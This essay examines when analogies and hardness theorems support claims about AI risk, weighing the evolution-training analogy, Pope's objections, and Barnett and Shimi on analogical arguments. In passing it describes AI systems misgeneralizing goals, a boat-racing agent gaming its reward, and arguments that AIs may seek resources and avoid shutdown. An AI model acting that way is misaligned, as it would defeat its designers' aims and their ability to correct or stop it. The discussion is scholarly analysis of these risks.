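The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes determination rules, a general version of what Hadamard added. Suppose a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match on all of these, and the buyer values one at $5,000, the other must also be worth $5,000 to that buyer. We still need to know the first car's value, because the rule alone doesn't give a price. Similarly, the roots and the value at 0 determine an even function if it grows slowly enough. They don't determine functions in general, so showing that two functions match in those respects doesn't prove that they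 match in others.

### Six checks

A resemblance therefore implies a formal result only if the target meets every condition that the proof uses. When someone draws a conclusion about AI from a hardness theorem, six checks will usually show whether the target meets them.

1. Define both problems. Euler also conjectured, by analogy with polygons, that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always comes to 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with flat faces gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. According to Siu, in *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning*, mathematicians found a number of counterexamples even after Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a proof in 1811, partly because it was unclear what counted as a polyhedron. "Harmful" and "human-like" are much less clear than that.
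2. Give a mapping in the right direction. A known hard problem has to reduce to the AI task, not the other way round.
3. Confirm that the mapped instances belong to the class in the conclusion. The reduction behind the Ingenia Theorem uses distributions that may look nothing like human behaviour, although its conclusion is about human behaviour.
4. State the guarantee. A result may cover the worst case or the average case, and exact answers or approximate ones. Yao's theorem covers error rates that shrink exponentially, so it doesn't support his summary's claim about one error in a million.
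5. Substitute something known to be easy, and see whether the proof still runs. Guerzhoy did this with ImageNet. Putting *e*ˣ·sin(*x*)/*x* into Euler's argument is the same kind of test, with a case where we know the answer is wrong.
6. Name the bridge premise. Nayebi's lower bound grows with the number of unrelated objectives, so anyone who uses it to call human values intractable has to assume that people have an enormous number of unrelated values.

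Often the quickest check is to apply the same argument to a familiar case. According to one argument, nobody can contain a superintelligence, because it could run any program and then do harm if the program stops. A prisoner with a pencil and unlimited paper can also work through any program by hand, and can resolve to attack a guard if the program stops. No algorithm can predict what every such prisoner will do, but the guards can still lock the door. If a superintelligence is harder to hold than a prisoner, the reason must be something else, such as an ability to find a way through any door. The argument would then depend on that premise, which undecidability does not support.

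An argument can also pass a substitution test because nobody has thought of the case that would make it fail. Sandifer says that Euler's contemporaries don't seem to have raised the objection about *e*ˣ.

An argument can fail a check and still have a true conclusion, as Euler's does, but the theorem then can't make that conclusion certain. Siu quotes Pólya's warning: "What is worse is to sell heuristic reasoning for rigorous proof." A failed attempt at a proof still has some value. Guerzhoy notes that he could locate the mistake in van Rooij and colleagues' argument because they had written it out formally, whereas a mistake in a looser argument might have gone unnoticed.

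### What an unproved likeness can support

Most analogies about AI fail these checks because nobody has defined the target as a mathematical problem. They can still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pharmacologist Schaumann, who in 1934 was testing compounds with a structure similar to morphine's. One of them made the tails of mice curve into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and later on people showed that it did. The resemblance gave him a good reason to run those tests, even though he didn't know everything that determines whether a drug relieves pain.

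The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed two conditions for a plausible analogy. The first, "prior association", requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature we want to infer. The second, "potential for generalization", requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. Like Hesse, Bartha cares more about connections within each case than about the number of similarities between them. But he doesn't require the connection to be causal. It can also be a proof or a statistical correlation.

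Euler's conjecture satisfied both of Bartha's conditions in 1734. The connection was the proof that a polynomial's roots determine it, and nobody then knew of a reason for this to fail for sin(*x*)/*x*. The example also shows that meeting the conditions guarantees little, because an analogy can meet them when people don't yet know about the difference that matters. In this case, dividing a polynomial by a factor for each of its roots leaves only a constant, but doing the same to an infinite series can leave a factor such as *e*ˣ.

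Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In his view, a good analogical inference depends on a particular fact about the two systems. In 1610 Galileo reported that bright points appeared on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and grew until the sunlit area reached them. Mountain tops on Earth catch the morning sun in the same way, so Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains, and he calculated that some were about four miles high. The inference was justified by the fact that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on the moon. The Earth was only a convenient example, and Norton says Galileo could equally have pointed to a person turning towards a lantern, whose nose is lit before the rest of the face.

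The moon Galileo observed also had large depressions that resembled seas. They contain no water, so anyone who inferred water from the resemblance would have been wrong. Norton thinks we can judge which of these inferences to trust only from facts about the moon. He complains that Bartha's theory keeps gaining criteria but still leaves the important decisions to intuition.

Bartha (2020) agrees that no single formula covers every analogy, but he thinks Norton's account works only for a limited range of them. We often use an analogy *because* we don't know whether the two systems share the relevant fact. Schaumann, for example, didn't know whether his compound acted on the body as morphine does, so telling him to rely on that fact would not have helped. In a response to critics, Norton maintained that a rule of inference succeeds only where the facts suit it.

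For AI, Bartha and Norton each seem to be right about a different stage of an inquiry. Nobody yet knows most of the facts that would justify an analogy with advanced AI, so Bartha's conditions are a reasonable way to decide which analogies to take seriously. The next step, on Norton's account, is to look for the shared fact directly.

### Evolution and the goals of AI

A prominent analogy about AI safety compares training with evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who don't try to spread their genes as much as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems similarly won't pursue what their designers train them to pursue.

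Their argument gives a reason to expect this. Selection acts on what creatures do, whatever their motives. For our ancestors, a taste for sweetness and a wish to get enough energy to raise children would both have led to ripe fruit. Selection produced the taste, which worked well enough at the time. Later, people learned to make things their ancestors never encountered, and satisfying the taste no longer reliably gave them energy to raise children. People now sweeten drinks with sucralose, which provides almost no energy, and use contraception.

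Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score. The score also depends on behaviour, so an AI could acquire a motive that earns high scores in training but leads to quite different behaviour once the AI has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system can end up wanting the wrong thing even if the reward is right. This differs from the problem with the boat-racing system that circled around collecting points, whose designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

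In Bartha's terms, the prior association is good, and there is some direct evidence that the mechanism also exists in AI. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported on a program trained to collect a coin that always lay at the far right of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right end. It went for the coin much more often if they had moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. So training can produce the wrong goal, and in a simple game the designers could largely correct this by varying the examples. It is less clear whether they could do so for a system that faces situations nobody thought to include.

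### Which process corresponds to training?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that evolution is the wrong source. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues against a related prediction about abilities. Evolution produced human brains, which then gained new abilities far faster than evolution could have added them. Some people expect a similar "sharp left turn" in AI, in which training produces something inside the AI that gains abilities far faster than training could add them.

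Pope replied that human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Each generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps, but what the animals learn dies with them, and selection only slightly changes the genes they pass on. Culture let humans keep what each generation had learned. AI training already keeps what a network learns, so AI can't make the same sudden gain by starting to keep it.

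In other essays, Pope has raised a similar objection to the analogy about goals. Natural selection shaped people's motives only indirectly, through genes that build a brain with some innate rewards. The brain then learns what to want during its lifetime. A developer, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will act. Pope therefore thinks that a person's learning resembles AI training more than evolution does.

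Analogies often allow more than one matching. Pólya notes that a triangle corresponds to a tetrahedron if we think of it as a figure enclosed by the fewest possible flat sides, and to any pyramid if we think of it as every point of a base joined to a single point outside it. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can suggest different theorems. The table shows the two ways of matching AI training.

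| | AI training | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The network's parameters | Genes | Connections in the brain |
| What guides the change | A score that developers choose | The number of surviving descendants | Innate rewards, such as pleasure and pain |
| What results | Goals that nobody can yet predict well | People who mostly don't aim to spread their genes | People who often value what has rewarded them |

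The last column is somewhat more encouraging. Most people come to care about things their innate rewards favour, such as food and company. But many people refuse a drug because they know how good it would feel, and parents who reward their children for sharing don't always raise generous adults. So even if Pope has chosen the better source, that doesn't show that an AI would adopt its designers' aims.

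The learners also differ in what they can understand. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't easily have given them a desire for it. A language model trained on human writing probably has some concept of what its designers want, which removes one obstacle to giving it the right goal. However, as Nick Bostrom has argued, a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Most biologists, for example, understand genetic fitness well but don't try to maximise their own.

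Pope's critics have also questioned his standard of evidence and his biology. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that we would have to reject most arguments from past cases if we ignored every case whose mechanism we understood and which didn't directly apply to AI. That is a fair objection to the word "no" in Pope's title. But Pope also identifies a specific difference between the two processes, and such a difference should reduce our confidence in the analogy on both Bartha's and Norton's accounts.

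*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, and quotes his claim that each generation's learning is lost. But young songbirds copy the songs of adults, and chimpanzees learn from one another how to use tools. If cultural learning is that common, it can't by itself explain why only human abilities grew so fast. This weakens Pope's explanation, but it doesn't strengthen the prediction he was attacking, because people who don't know what caused that growth can't say whether the same cause will operate in AI.

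### "May not" and "will not"

Like AI developers, dog breeders select for behaviour without fully understanding the process that produces motives. Yet most pet dogs seem to like their owners, and they still behave well in cars and flats, which their ancestors never saw. This would be hard to explain if selecting for behaviour always produced motives that the selector didn't want.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that dogs have never been cleverer than their breeders or able to remake their surroundings, and that human motives diverged from genetic fitness only after humans were both. That difference is relevant, but it leaves humans as the only known case of the kind they describe, and we can't estimate from one case how often such a process goes wrong.

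The evolution analogy therefore refutes the claim that a system trained for some result will *always* pursue it, since one counterexample is enough. It also supports the claim that a trained AI *may not* pursue its designers' aims, because the mechanism is plausible and has appeared in small experiments. It doesn't establish that AI *will not* pursue them. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises about how wide a range of motives fits the training data and how well designers can detect and correct the wrong ones. Experiments on trained networks can provide evidence about both, though further study of human evolution probably can't.

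### Should people use analogies about AI risk at all?

Matthew Barnett would go further and use far fewer analogies of any kind. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, he accepts that analogies can help explain a concept, but says people constantly mistake them for arguments or intend them as such. He thinks they often give the impression that the speaker has a specific, credible model of AI when no such model exists.

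Barnett also thinks people apply a double standard. Those who worry about AI are quick to reject the comparison of AI to Google Maps, a harmless tool. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, points out that engineers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas nobody builds modern AI systems that way. Barnett agrees that the comparison is bad, but he asks whether comparing people living with advanced AI to chimpanzees living with humans is much better, and why nobody examines that comparison as strictly.

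Cotra gives a good example of examining an analogy strictly, pointing out that Google Maps is predictable because people wrote its rules, which isn't true of AI. The chimpanzee analogy is less convincing. Chimpanzees are at our mercy because we are more capable and often want the land they live on, but nobody trained humans to look after chimpanzees. People disagree about whether such training would work, and the analogy can't settle that.

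The evolution analogy holds up better against Barnett's criticism than most analogies do because it includes a mechanism researchers can test. It is still far from a model, since it gives no estimate of how far an AI's goals would drift or in what direction.

As a compromise, one of Barnett's readers suggested using analogies freely but treating them as weak evidence, to be overridden by explicit models and "reference classes" (sets of similar past cases). This is sensible, although the line between an analogy and a reference class isn't sharp. Evolution is an analogy for AI training, but it could also count as a reference class with very few cases.

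*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* writes out the form of such arguments: cigarettes can do more harm than good, and governments regulate them; AI is sufficiently similar to cigarettes in the relevant ways; so governments should regulate AI. The argument depends almost entirely on whether AI is similar "in the relevant ways". Governments regulate cigarettes because researchers measured how many smokers they kill, and the comparison provides no such measurement for AI. Loose comparisons may also do harm. The Institute for Law & AI's review *AI is Like…* argues that metaphors for AI can strongly affect how governments respond to the technology.

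Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, has defended a more permissive approach. Scientists usually test their predictions, and engineers try things, watch them fail and fix them. Neither method works as usual on a system that doesn't exist yet, and researchers might get only one attempt at a sufficiently dangerous system. Shimi concludes that alignment researchers should use every source of knowledge they can, including philosophy and theoretical computer science. He also asks them to explain how each method is supposed to produce knowledge, so that others can check it.

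Using many kinds of evidence helps only if they can fail independently. To the extent that the comparisons with evolution, corporations and chimpanzees all assume a powerful agent whose aims differ from ours, they are closer to one reason for concern than to three, because they will all fail if that assumption is wrong.

One of Shimi's examples uses a result about the simplex method, a common way to find the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest diet that contains enough of each nutrient. The method takes exponential time in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the expected time becomes polynomial if any input is changed slightly at random. Slow inputs are hard to hit by accident because a small random change to one usually produces an input that the method solves quickly.

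Shimi compares these peaks to harmless goals. Bostrom argued that most goals give an AI a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for certain simplified environments, where most variations of any goal favour such behaviour. In Shimi's analogy, the goals that don't favour it are the rare peaks, so developers would struggle to find one.

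The comparison makes the bridge premise easy to see. Turner's theorems count goals but don't show how training selects among them. A developer deliberately aiming for a peak differs from someone who lands at random, and Shimi himself suggests this as one way the argument could fail.

Another of Shimi's examples concerns Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what we want once we try hard to maximise it. If you normally put on running shoes only to go for a run, but then try to maximise how often you put them on, you will keep putting them on without running. People sometimes object that the law assumes we have fixed "true values", when in fact our values change. Shimi replies, as a complexity theorist would, that a fixed target is easier to hit than a moving one, so if Goodhart's law makes the fixed target hard to hit, the moving one must be at least as hard.

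This works if a fixed target counts as a target that moves by zero, because a method that can hit every moving target can then hit the fixed ones too. But a particular moving target may be easier to hit than a fixed one. If people's wishes tend to drift towards whatever they are given, poor aim might matter less than it would with fixed wishes, though many people would not call that success. Shimi accepts that the ranking is debatable, but thinks the comparison is still useful because people can argue about which problem is harder without first settling whether anyone has true values.
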